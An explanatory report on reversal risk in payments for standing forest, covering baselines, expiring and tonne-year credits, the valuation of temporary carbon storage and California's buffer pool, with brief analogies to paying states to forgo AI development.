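# Permanence, reversal risk and buffer pools in payments for standing forest, and what they imply for paying states to forgo AI development

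## What permanence means and how a paid-for result is reversed

In payments for standing forest, governments, companies and international funds pay landowners, communities or whole countries to leave trees uncut. Forests hold large amounts of carbon, and clearing or burning them releases it as carbon dioxide, the main gas behind climate change. The payments are meant to prevent those emissions. Most of these schemes are called REDD+, which stands for reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation.

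The payer usually pays for standing forest after someone has measured the result, but the next year the owner can clear the forest or a fire can destroy it. An agreement that paid a state to hold back AI development would have the same problem, since the state could take the payment and then resume development. Forest programmes have been working on this problem since about 2000.

### From a baseline to a payment

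Every such payment starts from a baseline, an estimate of what would have happened without it. Government programmes call this the reference level. For a forest under pressure, the baseline is usually a rate of clearing projected from past years. Some years later, a surveyor measures how much forest has actually been cleared. The result is the difference between expected and observed clearing. According to West et al. (2025), avoided-deforestation projects earn their credits on the basis of this comparison. Such credits make up nearly a quarter of the voluntary carbon market, where no law requires companies to buy.

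A credit is a tradable unit representing one tonne of carbon dioxide kept out of or removed from the atmosphere. Some funders pay cash for the measured result instead of buying credits. The Green Climate Fund, which operates under the UN climate convention, has run a pilot programme of cash payments to countries, and UN-REDD's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) describes the technical help countries needed to access it.

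A paid-for result is permanent if it lasts as long as the payer's purpose requires. An article in *Ready for take-off?* (2025), an issue of the carbon-market magazine *Carbon Mechanisms Review*, cites the usual definition, under which results must last over periods "meaningful for mitigating climate change", and adds that there is no agreed minimum. *Options for addressing the risk of non-permanence for land-based mitigation* (2024), from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), points out that warming depends on the cumulative total of carbon dioxide emitted, so a reduction has to hold for thousands of years or something else has to make up for its loss. Crediting programmes, however, typically commit to monitoring a forest for a fixed period such as 40 or 100 years.

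What a payer loses when a forest is destroyed depends on how the payer used the result. Suppose an airline emits a tonne of carbon dioxide and buys one forest credit to offset it. If the forest then burns and nobody replaces the credit, both the airline's tonne and the forest's are in the atmosphere. Carbon Mechanisms Review explains that if the airline used the credit to meet a legal limit, global emissions end up higher than they would have been without the trade. A donor government that paid cash and claimed no right to emit loses the benefit it paid for, apart from the value of the delay, but its payment has not allowed any emissions elsewhere.

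### A worked example

A reversal is a later loss that cancels some or all of a result already credited or paid for. FAO illustrates this with an imaginary project in a forest that holds 160 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Foresters count stored carbon as the carbon dioxide it would form if released. Without the project, clearing would remove 5 tonnes a year for 30 years and then stop, because little forest would remain to exploit. The project slows the loss to 3 tonnes a year but does not stop it. In year 16 a wildfire strikes, and the forest loses 25 tonnes that year.

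| Years | Baseline loss per year | Actual loss per year | Saved over the period | Baseline stock at end | Actual stock at end | Gap between stocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–15 | 5 | 3 | +30 | 85 | 115 | 30 |
| 16 | 5 | 25 | −20 | 80 | 90 | 10 |
| 17–30 | 5 | 3 | +28 | 10 | 48 | 38 |
| 31–40 | 0 | 3 | −30 | 10 | 18 | 8 |

A programme can keep these accounts by comparing stocks or by adding up flows. To compare stocks, it takes the carbon the real forest holds at a given date and subtracts what the baseline forest would have held. To add up flows, it subtracts each year's actual loss from that year's baseline loss and sums the results. Both methods give the same answer because both forests start at 160 and a stock is the starting amount minus all losses since. In year 40, the stocks differ by 18 − 10 = 8 tonnes, and the flows sum to 30 − 20 + 28 − 30 = 8 tonnes. Programmes choose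 whichever is easier to measure. Those that pay for avoided deforestation often use flows, multiplying the area cleared by an emission rate per hectare.

The UN rules for credits under Article 6.4 of the Paris Agreement put the stock comparison into a formula. UNFCCC's *Addressing non-permanence and reversals in mechanism methodologies*, a standard adopted in October 2025, defines the net change in storage over a reporting period as

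ΔS = (actual stock at end − actual stock at start) − (baseline stock at end − baseline stock at start)

and counts a reversal whenever ΔS falls below zero in any report after the first. (A loss in the first period cancels nothing, because no credits exist yet.) For year 16 of the example, ΔS = (90 − 115) − (80 − 85) = −20. The fire year took 25 tonnes out of the forest, but the baseline forest would have lost 5 that year anyway, so the reversal is 20.

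After year 30, the project keeps losing 3 tonnes a year, the same rate that had earned it credits until then. But the baseline forest has stopped shrinking, so each further tonne lost now reduces the earlier savings. A programme that issued credits in every year the project lost less than the baseline would have issued 58, and by year 40 only 8 of them would still correspond to carbon in trees. FAO infers that a project that reduces clearing avoids reversal only if it ends clearing before clearing would have ended by itself.

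That inference depends on knowing when clearing would have ended, and nobody can observe a baseline. An estimate of what would have happened may be fairly good for next year but is closer to a guess for thirty years out. Some programmes therefore reset the baseline every few years, never setting it above the level of clearing the paid party has just achieved.

### Sudden loss, a return to the old rate, and catching up

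People often use "reversal" for any bad news about a paid-for forest, so the word covers three different events. The example shows how they differ. Suppose there is no fire, and payments stop at the end of year 15, when the real forest holds 115 tonnes against 85 in the baseline.

A sudden loss, such as a fire or a season of heavy logging, shrinks the 30-tonne gap at once, and every programme counts it as a reversal.

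Suppose instead that clearing returns to its old rate of 5 tonnes a year. The real forest and the baseline forest then shrink at the same rate, and the gap between them stays at 30 tonnes. The payer gets nothing new but keeps what it paid for, so measured against the baseline, there has been no reversal.

If the owners instead catch up by clearing 8 tonnes a year, the gap closes by 3 tonnes a year and is gone by year 25. The result is then fully reversed, even though no single year looks disastrous.

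The distinction between returning and catching up is less clear because forests are finite. If clearing at 5 tonnes a year continues past year 30, the baseline forest has stopped shrinking while the real one still has 40 tonnes to lose. The saved 30 tonnes are gone by year 36, so the gain was only a six-year delay. *Forest Mitigation* (Federici, Lee and Herold, 2018) makes the same argument about a policy that halts all extraction for a single year and then lapses, which postpones the emissions but prevents none.

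Under the UNFCCC standard, the comparison changes once a project stops earning credits. From then on, any loss is measured against the stock the forest held on the last day of crediting instead of against the baseline. Five years of clearing at the old rate would take the example from 115 tonnes to 90 and count as a reversal of 25, although the gap with the baseline had not changed. Five years at the project's reduced rate would also count, as a reversal of 15 tonnes. The UNFCCC describes this method as conservative in most instances, meaning that it errs towards finding too much reversal. Whether a return to the old rate breaches a contract therefore depends on which comparison the contract specifies, and leaving this unspecified risks a dispute.

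### Who caused the loss

Programmes also sort reversals by cause. An avoidable reversal is one that the paid party chose or could have prevented. Under the UNFCCC standard, these include felling, land conversion, and losses from neglect, illegal acts or bankruptcy. The standard also treats a missing monitoring report as an avoidable reversal, so that the paid party does not gain by failing to report. Unavoidable reversals come from events outside the paid party's control, such as wildfire, pests, hurricanes, war, and illegal logging by outsiders whom the owner has no legal means to stop.

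A shared reserve can reasonably cover unavoidable reversals. Fires strike some places and spare others, so many projects can each contribute a little to the reserve and draw on it if they burn. Scale also helps, because a fire that wipes out a small project may only slow progress across a whole country. But scale is not always enough. FAO notes that Canada's 2023 fires would probably have counted as a major reversal even at national scale, had Canada been seeking credits for its forests.

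If the common reserve covered logging by the paid party, a landowner who had sold credits for an uncut forest could accept a developer's offer, keep the credit income, and leave the other members of the pool to bear the loss. Economists call this moral hazard: cover against a loss weakens the insured party's reason to prevent it. Most programmes therefore require landowners to make good avoidable reversals at their own expense. This requirement depends on enforcement, and some programmes let the common reserve cover the loss when the owner has gone bankrupt.

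The temptation to clear the forest can also grow after the contract is signed, because a payment that exceeds the profit from farming today may fall short when crop prices rise. Dutschke and Angelsen (2008), in *How do we ensure permanence and assign liability?*, list this among the main risks to a paid-for forest. They suggest a clause that raises the payment when the price of a commodity such as soy or palm oil leaves an agreed range.

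The distinction between avoidable and unavoidable losses is hard to apply to governments. The UNFCCC standard, which covers only projects, classes a loss as unavoidable when a change in law stops the project from carrying out its plan for limiting risk. This is fair to a project developer, who does not make the law. But when the government itself is paid, repealing a forest law is its own choice, so the resulting loss should count as avoidable. Dutschke and Angelsen observe that climate agreements presume states will comply with treaties, and that legal means of forcing them to do so are limited. Avoidable losses, which no reserve can safely insure, are therefore also the hardest to recover when a state causes them.

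### Removing the motive or fencing off the forest

Crediting programmes treat a cut in fossil fuel use as permanent, even though coal, oil and gas left in the ground could in principle be extracted later. FAO gives several reasons. Unlike forests, underground deposits do not burn in a dry summer. A wind farm supplies the electricity that coal would have supplied, so no unmet demand builds up, and the saving stands even if the wind farm eventually closes. A late reversal of the year-31 type would require the world to exhaust its fossil fuels, which at current rates of use is far off.

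CCQI, an initiative that scores the quality of carbon credits, does see a material risk of reversal when the owner of an oil field is paid to shut it down, because someone may extract the oil once the protection ends. Drivers want as much petrol as before, the oil is still there, and the owner can reopen the wells. The wind farm removed the motive to extract the fuel it displaces, whereas the payment to the owner only restricts supply.

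Some forest programmes only stop people from cutting trees, while others address their reasons for doing so. Guards can keep illegal loggers out of a reserve, but the loggers may return when the guards leave. Helping nearby farmers grow more on land already cleared addresses their reason for clearing more. FAO expects the results of this second approach to last better, but concedes that few programmes manage it and that small projects may find it impossible.

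Some forest specialists reject the special treatment of fossil fuels. Federici and colleagues reply that energy policy also gets reversed, as when countries give up nuclear power, and Dutschke and Angelsen argue that fuel saved now may simply raise consumption later. They are right that no sector is immune to reversal, but their examples do not remove the difference between demand that something else has met and demand that is only being held back. A better argument for holding demand back is that it may pass. Dutschke and Angelsen note that countries have tended to clear forest quickly during one phase of development and then stabilise, so a payment that lasts through that phase could end without the forest being lost.

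### The remedies

Programmes have developed a handful of remedies for reversal, and the cases from California, Mozambique, New Zealand and elsewhere test how well they work.

- A temporary credit expires after a set period, and its holder must then renew or replace it.
- Tonne-year crediting awards a fraction of a credit for each year that a tonne stays stored, so that a later loss only stops further awards.
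- An issuance deduction holds back part of the measured result for good, to cover losses that may come later.
- A buffer pool is a shared reserve of unsold credits, which the programme cancels to make up for reversals in any contributing project.
- Replenishment refills that pool out of the paid party's later results.
- A clawback obliges the paid party to return money or credits after a reversal.
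- Payment spread over time gives the paid party a sum for each year the forest stands, and the payer stops paying when it falls.

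## Expiring credits and payment by the year of storage

Governments tried expiring credits first, in the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) of the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty that limited the emissions of industrialised countries. Through the CDM, those countries could meet part of their limit by paying for projects in developing countries, which had no limits. An ordinary CDM credit, such as one from a wind farm, represented a permanent cut in emissions. Because a fire could undo the result of tree planting, negotiators agreed in 2003 that tree-planting credits would expire.

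### Two kinds of expiring credit

UNFCCC's *Modalities and procedures for afforestation and reforestation project activities* (2005) required developers of planting projects to choose between a short-term credit and a long-term one, and to keep to their choice.

The short credit, the temporary certified emission reduction (tCER), expired at the end of the commitment period after the one in which the CDM issued it. Commitment periods were the spans over which countries had to meet their limits, from 2008 to 2012 and from 2013 to 2020, so a tCER issued in 2012 lasted until the end of 2020. Inspectors checked each project every five years, and after each check the developer could receive tCERs for all the carbon the trees had stored since planting. New tCERs could replace the expiring ones while the trees stood, but after a fire there would be fewer new ones, and the buyer would have to find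 other units to cover the shortfall.

The long-term credit, or lCER, lasted until the end of the project's crediting period. This was either a single term of up to 30 years or a term of up to 20 years that the developer could renew twice. Each inspection produced lCERs only for carbon added since the previous one. If inspectors found that carbon had been lost, the countries holding the project's lCERs had 30 days to replace their share of the loss. If the developer sent no inspection report within 120 days of a reminder, those countries had to replace every lCER from the project. A country could replace an expiring tCER with another tCER, but needed a permanent unit to replace an expiring lCER.

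In both cases, the country that had used the credit towards its limit had to replace it. The landowner owed nothing unless the sale contract included a penalty. Owners who sold tCERs still had a reason to protect the trees, since each inspection brought new credits to sell. An owner who sold lCERs had already been paid for decades of storage and would lose only the credits from future growth if they felled the trees.

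The CDM never applied these rules to standing forest. The mandate recorded in UNFCCC (2003) covered only afforestation and reforestation, which mean planting trees on land without forest. It listed problems the rules had to address, including non-permanence, uncertainty and leakage, which is the displacement of clearing or emissions to land outside the project. Non-permanence alone cannot explain why negotiators admitted planting but left out avoided deforestation, because planted trees burn too. Leakage and baselines were harder problems for standing forest, since loggers kept out of one forest can move to another. Governments had also set their Kyoto targets before deciding how far forests would count. Critics feared that large numbers of cheap credits from slower tropical clearing would let industrialised countries meet those targets while doing little to cut emissions at home.

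### Why few buyers wanted them

FAO reports that planting projects make up less than 1 percent of registered CDM activities. Few governments wanted expiring credits. The European Union's emissions trading system, which requires power stations and factories to hold a permit for each tonne they emit, did not accept them, so companies had little reason to buy them either.

Buyers disliked that the credits expired, couldn't be saved for a later commitment period, and had to be replaced by the country that used them. If a European government had let its companies use tCERs and one went bankrupt before its credits expired, the government would have had to replace them. The environmental economists Groom and Venmans (2022) attribute Europe's exclusion of the credits to this open-ended liability and to doubts about whether the projects were additional, meaning that they would not have happened without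 the payment. They point out that under the CDM, offsetting a tonne emitted today requires a new one-tonne forestry project every 20 years, forever.

The poor sales are weak evidence against expiring credits as such, because buyers could never use them in the largest carbon market. The end of the Kyoto Protocol's commitment periods is stronger evidence. FAO notes that governments agreed on no third period after 2020, so nobody will enforce the Protocol's duty to replace lost carbon. An lCER from a 30-year project that began in 2006 was due to expire in 2036, 16 years after the last commitment period closed. Buyer liability protected the climate only while the buyers' governments kept renewing their commitments.

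### The price of a temporary credit

A buyer who wants to cover one tonne for good can buy a permanent credit today at price P. The alternative is to buy a temporary credit that lasts T years and then a permanent one when it expires. If the price of permanent credits grows at a rate g each year, the later purchase will cost P(1+g)^T. Money set aside today earns interest at a rate r, so the buyer needs to set aside only P((1+g)/(1+r))^T now. The most the buyer should pay for the temporary credit is the amount saved by waiting:

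value of temporary credit = P[1 − ((1+g)/(1+r))^T]

With r at 5 percent, the formula gives these values as a share of P:

| Yearly growth in the permanent price | Credit lasting 5 years | Credit lasting 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22% | 77% |
| 3% | 9% | 44% |
| 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 6% | −5% | −33% |

A temporary credit is worth nothing when the price of a permanent credit grows as fast as the buyer's money. A buyer who sets aside today's price, P, will then have exactly enough for the permanent credit in year 5 or year 30, so putting off the purchase saves nothing. If the price grows faster, waiting costs money, and the buyer would have to be paid to accept a temporary credit.

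A fixed limit on total emissions tends to produce a zero value. Groom and Venmans (2024), in *The Social Value of Temporary Carbon Removals and Delayed Emissions*, explain this with Hotelling's rule, a result about exhaustible resources such as oil. If a government fixes the total carbon dioxide its economy may ever emit, the right to emit becomes a limited stock, which owners can use now or keep for later. Owners would sell if the price of that right grew more slowly than other investments and hoard if it grew faster, so in an efficient market the price rises at the discount rate.

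Under such a budget, a tonne stored today and released before the target date still counts against the total, so storing it does not make the target cheaper to reach. The zero value therefore reflects only how much storage helps meet the target. It leaves out any harm avoided while the tonne was stored, which Groom and Venmans regard as the flaw in using such prices to value temporary storage. They add that France's official carbon price rises faster than the discount rate, which would give temporary storage a negative value there.

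### Tonne-year crediting

Expiring credits require somebody to be around decades later to replace them. Tonne-year crediting removes that need by paying only for storage that has already happened. A tonne-year is one tonne stored for one year, and each programme decides how many tonne-years count as one permanent tonne, often 100. In FAO's example, 100 tonnes held for 10 years make 1,000 tonne-years and earn 10 credits. If the forest then burns, nobody owes anything for the 10 credits already sold.

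The simple version pays slowly, which is a problem for owners who need money at the start. As a compromise, some methods of the Climate Action Reserve, a US crediting programme, give an owner who commits to 30 years of storage 0.3 credits per tonne in the first year. The owner must make up for any loss during those 30 years and can earn more credits by extending the commitment. Australia instead makes a fixed deduction for projects that promise only 25 years.

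Even methods that use only physical quantities give different numbers of tonne-years for a permanent tonne. Groom and Venmans (2024) compare several such methods for a tonne stored for 50 years. Dividing 50 by 100 gives half a permanent tonne. The method Fearnside and colleagues published in 2000 gives 42 percent, because it allows for the gradual absorption of part of any emission by oceans and plants. The method of Moura Costa and Wilson, from the same year, can give more than 90 percent. Because of that absorption, a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted today adds only about 52 tonne-years to the atmosphere over a century. Their method therefore counts storing a tonne for about 52 years as a full offset, even if all the carbon escapes the next day. CarbonPlan, a non-profit research group, calls the results of this method physically invalid.

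Groom and Venmans object that all of these methods ignore everything after year 100, although the warming from an emission lasts for many centuries. They also object that the methods tend to treat storage in the last 50 of those 100 years as equal to storage in the first 50, so a project has no reason to start early.

### Pricing the damage avoided

Economists value temporary storage using the social cost of carbon instead of tonne-years. The social cost is an estimate, in today's money, of all the damage that one extra tonne of carbon dioxide will cause. Storing a tonne for 50 years amounts to removing a tonne now and emitting one in year 50, so the storage is worth today's social cost minus the discounted social cost of an emission in year 50. This is the temporary-credit formula with the social cost of carbon in place of the market price.

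In this version the value never falls to zero. *Realizing the social value of impermanent carbon credits* (Balmford, Keshav and colleagues, 2023) explains that an emission next year causes nearly the same damage as one today. When valued next year, each part of that damage is one year closer, which raises its present value by the discount rate. But next year's emission does no harm this year, so the social cost of carbon grows a little more slowly than the discount rate. The difference is the value of a year's delay.

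Parisa, Marland and colleagues (2022), in *The time value of carbon storage*, used this reasoning to argue that several tonnes stored briefly can equal one tonne stored permanently. They wanted to free forest owners from the long contracts that policymakers demand, which raise costs and discourage owners from taking part. World Resources Institute's *The Time Value of Carbon and Carbon Storage* had already drawn a similar equivalence from the US government's 2010 estimates of the social cost of carbon. One of Parisa's co-authors gives an example in an article for Ohio State University. If carbon costs $50 a tonne and the discount rate is about 5 percent, $50 a year from now is worth $47.56 today, so storing a tonne for a year is worth $2.44. About 20 tonnes stored for a year therefore equal one tonne stored permanently.

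That ratio depends almost entirely on the interest rate and on the assumption of a flat carbon price. At 3 percent, the same calculation gives 34 tonnes. Two of the paper's five authors worked for NCX, a company that traded in short-term forest credits. Meyer, NCX's head of science, submitted the paper to the UN body that was writing the Article 6.4 rules.

Groom and Venmans (2023), in *The social value of offsets*, added a climate model. They paired each of 16 models of how carbon dioxide leaves the atmosphere with each of 16 models of how the planet warms, and simulated one temporary removal in all 256 pairs. Cooling began within a few years, stayed roughly constant while the carbon was in storage, and faded soon after its release. Groom and Venmans then valued the cooling, assuming that damage grows with the size of the economy and with the square of the temperature rise. They concluded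 that a tonne stored for 50 years is worth between 0.33 and 0.5 of a tonne stored permanently.

Their 2022 working paper and 2024 follow-up show how the ratio changes. The working paper uses a discount rate of 3.2 percent and economic growth of 2 percent. "Yearly risk" in the table combines the chance that the project fails with the chance that it stops being additional.

| Warming by 2100 | Yearly risk | 25 years | 50 years | 100 years | No end date |
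|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8°C | 0% | 24% | 44% | 70% | 100% |
| 1.8°C | 0.5% | 23% | 40% | 58% | 71% |
| 1.8°C | 6% | 11% | 13% | 14% | 14% |
| 3.1°C | 0% | 17% | 34% | 64% | 100% |
| 3.1°C | 0.5% | 16% | 31% | 51% | 67% |

A hotter future lowers the value of temporary storage relative to permanent storage, because the stored carbon is released when each extra tonne does more harm. The damage per degree and the warming per tonne are two of the most uncertain numbers in climate economics, but they don't affect this ratio because they change the value of both kinds of storage by the same proportion.

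The value of a temporary credit depends heavily on the gap between the discount rate (r) and the growth rate of the social cost (g). Under the temporary-credit formula with r = 3.2 percent and g = 2 percent, a tonne stored for 50 years is worth 44 percent of a permanent tonne, the same as the riskless figure in the table. A tonne stored for one year is worth 1.2 percent, so about 86 tonnes would have to be stored for a year to match one permanent tonne, over four times as many as in the $50 example.

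Risk can matter even more. The 6 percent row adds a 1.4 percent yearly chance of failure to a 4.6 percent chance of non-additionality. Groom and Venmans calibrated the second figure to an earlier finding by West and colleagues that only a tenth of tropical forest credits were additional. At 6 percent, even a project with no end date is worth only 14 percent of a permanent removal, and a longer contract adds almost nothing.

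Groom and Venmans propose replacing promises of permanent storage with 50-year contracts. LSE's *The social value of offsets* describes a developer who stores 2.5 tonnes for 50 years to compensate for one tonne emitted. After 50 years the developer has no further obligation, and can sell credits from the same forest again if it can show that the forest would still not survive without the money.

Balmford and colleagues, whose co-authors include Groom and Venmans, turned the method into a crediting scheme. The programme forecasts, on purpose pessimistically, when each project will lose its carbon. It subtracts the damage from those future losses and issues credits marked with the fraction that remains. The paper tries this on three imaginary 40-year projects at a discount rate of 3 percent:

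- a project that slows deforestation, with losses at a tenth of the baseline rate until it ends and at the full baseline rate afterwards
- a timber plantation that loses 1 percent of its credited carbon a year to disease, and half of the rest as waste at harvest
- a restored woodland with a 2 percent chance each year of burning down completely

Each credit in the paper was worth between 0.26 and 0.39 of a permanent tonne, so a buyer would need roughly three or four credits to match one permanent tonne. After correcting market prices for inflated baselines and leakage, the paper estimates the cost at $80 to $160 per permanent-equivalent tonne. Storage deep underground cost about $140 on average, though some sellers charged around $1,000. With a discount rate below 2 percent, the forest credits become much more expensive.

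The scheme also gives owners a reason to protect carbon they have already sold. If losses are smaller than forecast, the owner receives the difference as extra credits at the next assessment, and if they are larger, the programme deducts the excess from later credits. This incentive weakens as a project nears its end and has few credits left to earn. For losses after the project ends, the scheme relies on a shared insurance pool.

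### The carbon-budget objection

The main objection to all these ratios is that warming depends on cumulative emissions, so delaying an emission does not cancel it. Suppose the owner of the forest in FAO's 100-tonne example was about to clear it but waits 10 years in return for payment. The owner earns 10 credits and sells them to a company, which emits 10 tonnes that it would otherwise have cut. In year 11 the owner clears the forest. The atmosphere has then received 110 tonnes instead of the 100 it would have received without the deal, and no one owes any later payment or repair.

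In a 2023 paper for the campaign group Carbon Market Watch, Danny Cullenward examined how the climate value of storage depends on its duration, and noted that a large share of today's credits rely on temporary storage. FAO draws on that paper, and on work by Matthew Brander and Derik Broekhoff, to conclude that tonne-year crediting conflicts with the Paris Agreement's 1.5°C limit. Discounting would allow the world to exceed the limit as long as it did so far enough in the future. Broekhoff and colleagues told a UN consultation that the Agreement's commitment to limit warming extends beyond the next 100 years.

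In Mongabay's *Can impermanent carbon credits really offset forever emissions* (2023), Brander suggests selling forest credits in a separate market from permanent ones, or letting them expire, as they did under the CDM, so that the buyer has to act again.

Economists who favour equivalence accept the physics but reject the idea that only the final temperature matters. Balmford and colleagues compare that idea to a health target that covers only the life expectancy of people born after 2050. A treatment that gives people alive today an extra year would do nothing for that target, but most people would still want it. Groom and Venmans make a similar point about methane, which warms the planet strongly for about two decades and then mostly disappears. Someone who cared only about the long run would have little reason to cut it, yet climate scientists regard it as a serious problem.

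These arguments show that delay has value, but they don't settle whether it can offset a permanent emission, because people alive now get the cooler decades and later generations get the extra warming. How those are weighed against each other depends on the discount rate. Groom and Venmans acknowledge that at a discount rate of zero, temporary storage still has a positive value, but its value relative to permanent storage falls to zero because the damage from a permanent tonne adds up without limit. They defend a positive rate partly because later generations will probably be richer. A government that has promised to stay below a fixed temperature has already ruled out accepting later warming above that limit in return for cooler decades now, and for such a government the carbon-budget objection is decisive against using temporary credits as offsets.

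### Delay that outlasts the peak

Temporary storage can have a lasting benefit if it continues past the peak in global temperature. Suppose warming peaks in 2070. A forest that holds extra carbon from 2030 to 2090 lowers the peak, while one that releases it in 2050 only changes the path to the same peak. FAO also requires that the storage add to permanent emissions cuts rather than replace any of them.

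The climate scientist Damon Matthews has built an accounting proposal on this. In slides, Matthews (2023) recommends counting tonne-years without converting them into permanent tonnes. *Accounting for the climate benefit of temporary carbon storage in nature*, by Matthews and colleagues, gives the physical basis by showing that tonne-years of storage are proportional to degree-years of avoided warming. A country could report the tonne-years its forests had added, much as it reports emissions, and no company could use them to justify emitting more.

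*Temporary carbon storage can mitigate slow-responding climate changes* (2026) uses simulations to show that temporary storage also limits changes in the parts of the climate system that respond slowly to warming, in proportion to the years of storage. Its scenarios release the carbon after the world has reached net zero emissions. If the release came earlier, storage might change when warming peaks without lowering the peak. Groom and Venmans (2024) are more hopeful about early releases, because some dangerous changes, such as the melting of ice sheets, depend on how long warming lasts as well as how high it gets.

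Owners can also link temporary removals in a series. If each starts as the last one ends, the series has the same effect on temperature as one permanent removal. *The Value of Reversible Carbon Storage in a Zero-Emissions World* (2026) examines a plan to rent storage in soils and buy durable storage later, when it may be cheaper. The plan lowers temperatures at less cost than the alternatives the paper considers, provided that somebody keeps the promise to switch. According to the study, both the upkeep of the soils and the promise might lapse, as the duty to replace CDM credits did. Like temporary storage, a delay in AI development would be worth most if people used the time to prepare something better.

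Temporary storage can also avoid the carbon-budget objection if it is used to offset temporary warming. Venmans, Rickels and Groom (2025), in *Temporary carbon dioxide removals to offset methane emissions*, calculate that about 87 one-tonne removals lasting 30 years would offset one tonne of methane. The cooling and the warming then occur in roughly the same decades, so later generations are not made worse off for the benefit of earlier ones. The method suits cattle farmers better than airlines, whose carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for much longer than 30 years.

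Researchers still have not settled on a single conversion rate for carbon dioxide. *Can temporary carbon dioxide removal fix a long-term climate problem* (Watson and Bui, 2026) compares three competing methods, including Groom and Venmans's and a discounted version of tonne-years.

Few programmes accept tonne-years. The Climate Action Reserve does so for some project types, and an opinion article in Trellis, a business news site, reports that Canada has written tonne-year accounting into its federal offset regulations. The UN body that oversees Article 6.4 credits considered the approach and dropped it because of the carbon-budget problem. FAO found in 2024 that no existing programme had adopted Matthews's version, because carbon markets depend on credits that buyers can exchange one for one. A donor that pays cash and claims no right to emit doesn't need interchangeable credits. It could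 pay for each tonne-year as it passes, and if the forest later burned, it would lose only the future years of storage.

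## California's reserve of credits and the fires that drew on it

California issues its forest credits at full value, one per tonne, and insures them with a shared reserve. Companies in the state's carbon market, which covers about 75 percent of California's emission sources, may use a limited number of offset credits in place of emission permits. Forests supply about 80 percent of those offset credits. Owners earn them by keeping more carbon in their trees than similar forests in the region usually hold. The forests can be anywhere in the continental United States or in parts of coastal Alaska.

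### From contribution to cancelled credit

State law requires offsets to be permanent but does not define the word. The California Air Resources Board (CARB), which regulates the market, takes it to mean at least 100 years, so owners must keep the credited carbon in place for that long. The buffer pool covers only unavoidable losses, and owners who deliberately log the forest have to replace the credits themselves.

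Each time CARB issues credits to a project, it puts some of them in the pool, and the number depends on a list of risks. In *California's forest carbon offsets buffer pool is severely undercapitalized*, Badgley and colleagues (2022) give the rate for each risk and calculate how much of the pool had been set aside for it by January 2022.

| Risk | Share of a project's credits | Share of the pool |
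|---|---|---|
| Wildfire | 2–4% | 19% |
| Disease and insects | 3% | 18% |
| Other natural catastrophes, such as wind, ice and flood | 3% | 18% |
| Financial and management failure, such as bankruptcy | 1–9% | 44% |

In total, a project contributes between 8.7 and 19.2 percent of its credits. Owners who actively manage wildfire risk contribute a smaller share for fire. The share for financial risk is lowest for public land, tribal land, and land under a conservation easement (a lasting legal limit on its use). The rates don't vary by location, so CARB sets the same fire rate for a forest in upstate New York as for one in the arid West. Badgley and colleagues could find no analysis that justified any of these percentages.

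After a fire, the owner surveys the damage and an independent verifier checks the result. CARB then cancels one pool credit for each tonne lost, up to the number of credits the project has earned. Suppose a project earns 1 million credits, contributes 150,000 and sells 850,000, and a fire then destroys 400,000 tonnes. CARB cancels 400,000 pool credits, 250,000 of which came from other projects, and the 850,000 credits already sold stay valid. Any credit in the pool can cover any unavoidable loss, so a fire can use up credits that owners contributed to cover disease.

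But if the forest's carbon falls below its baseline, CARB ends the project and must cancel as many pool credits as the project has ever earned.

### How large a reserve has to be

Whether a pool lasts depends first on the yearly rate of loss. If fires and other events destroy a constant share p of the stored carbon each year, the share lost after 100 years is

1 − (1 − p)^100

A forest that loses 0.2 percent of its carbon a year loses about 18 percent in a century, and one that loses 0.5 percent a year loses about 39 percent. A reserve of 20 percent covers a century of losses at the first rate but runs out in year 45 at the second. The highest rate it can cover for a century is about 0.22 percent a year. California's highest contribution for fire risk, 4 percent, is enough for a century only if fires destroy no more than about 0.04 percent of the credited carbon a year. These figures leave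 out regrowth, so they somewhat overstate the lasting damage.

A reserve that is large enough on average can still fail if many losses happen at the same time. If 100 equal projects each have a 10 percent chance of burning down during the century, 10 will burn on average. If the fires are independent, a reserve that can replace 20 projects has less than a one in a thousand chance of falling short. But if a single severe drought would burn either all the projects or none, there is a 10 percent chance that all 100 burn, and the reserve would then cover only a fifth of the loss.

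Real forests lie between these extremes. Suppose there are n projects, each with a chance p of burning down, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them. The standard deviation of the share lost, which measures how far it typically strays from the average, is

√( p(1 − p) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n] )

Adding projects shrinks only the second term in the brackets. With 100 projects and no correlation, the standard deviation is 3 percentage points. With a correlation of 0.1, it is about 10 points, and adding more projects cannot bring it below 9.5. Pooling therefore protects well against a fire in one valley but poorly against a drought across the West. A reserve shared by states that had agreed to forgo AI development would have a similar weakness, because one state's decision to resume would give its rivals a reason to follow.

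### A century of fire cover in ten years

Badgley and colleagues tested the pool against the fires of its first decade. They used the official documents of all 148 forest projects with credits to calculate that owners had contributed 31.0 million credits to the pool by January 2022, about 6 million of them to cover fire risk. They then compared maps of the fires and the projects, and found six projects with significant burns.

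CARB had already verified losses of 1.1 million tonnes at two of the six projects, from fires in 2015 and 2018. The other four burned in 2020 and 2021 and had no official figures yet, so the researchers made their own estimates. They multiplied the carbon each project had last reported by the share of trees killed, which the US Forest Service maps from satellite images. Where the Forest Service had published no map, they used the share killed in an earlier fire in similar forest. They then subtracted the carbon in burned trees that owners would salvage for long-lasting wood products.

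The low estimate assumed fewer dead trees and more salvage than the high one. Adding the verified losses brought the total to between 5.7 and 6.8 million tonnes. The lower total is nearly a fifth of all the credits owners had contributed to the pool. It is 95 percent of the part meant to cover a century of fire losses, and the higher total is 114 percent of that part.

Disease could use up another part of the pool. Sudden oak death, an invasive disease, kills tanoak, a tree of the California and Oregon coast. Twenty projects together hold 14.2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in living tanoaks. Badgley and colleagues worked through three scenarios and compared each loss with the credits contributed for all disease and insects over a century:

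- Half the tanoaks die in the 10 projects with cooler climates, where the disease spreads most easily. The loss is 4.7 million tonnes, or 82 percent of those credits.
- Half die in the 17 projects that also contain California bay laurel, which spreads the disease without suffering much from it. The loss is 6.3 million tonnes, or 110 percent.
- Four-fifths die in all 20 projects. The loss is 9.1 million tonnes, or 159 percent.

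These are assumptions about the future, and CARB had not verified any loss from disease when the study came out. But all 20 projects lie within 50 kilometres of a confirmed infection, so any losses are unlikely to be independent.

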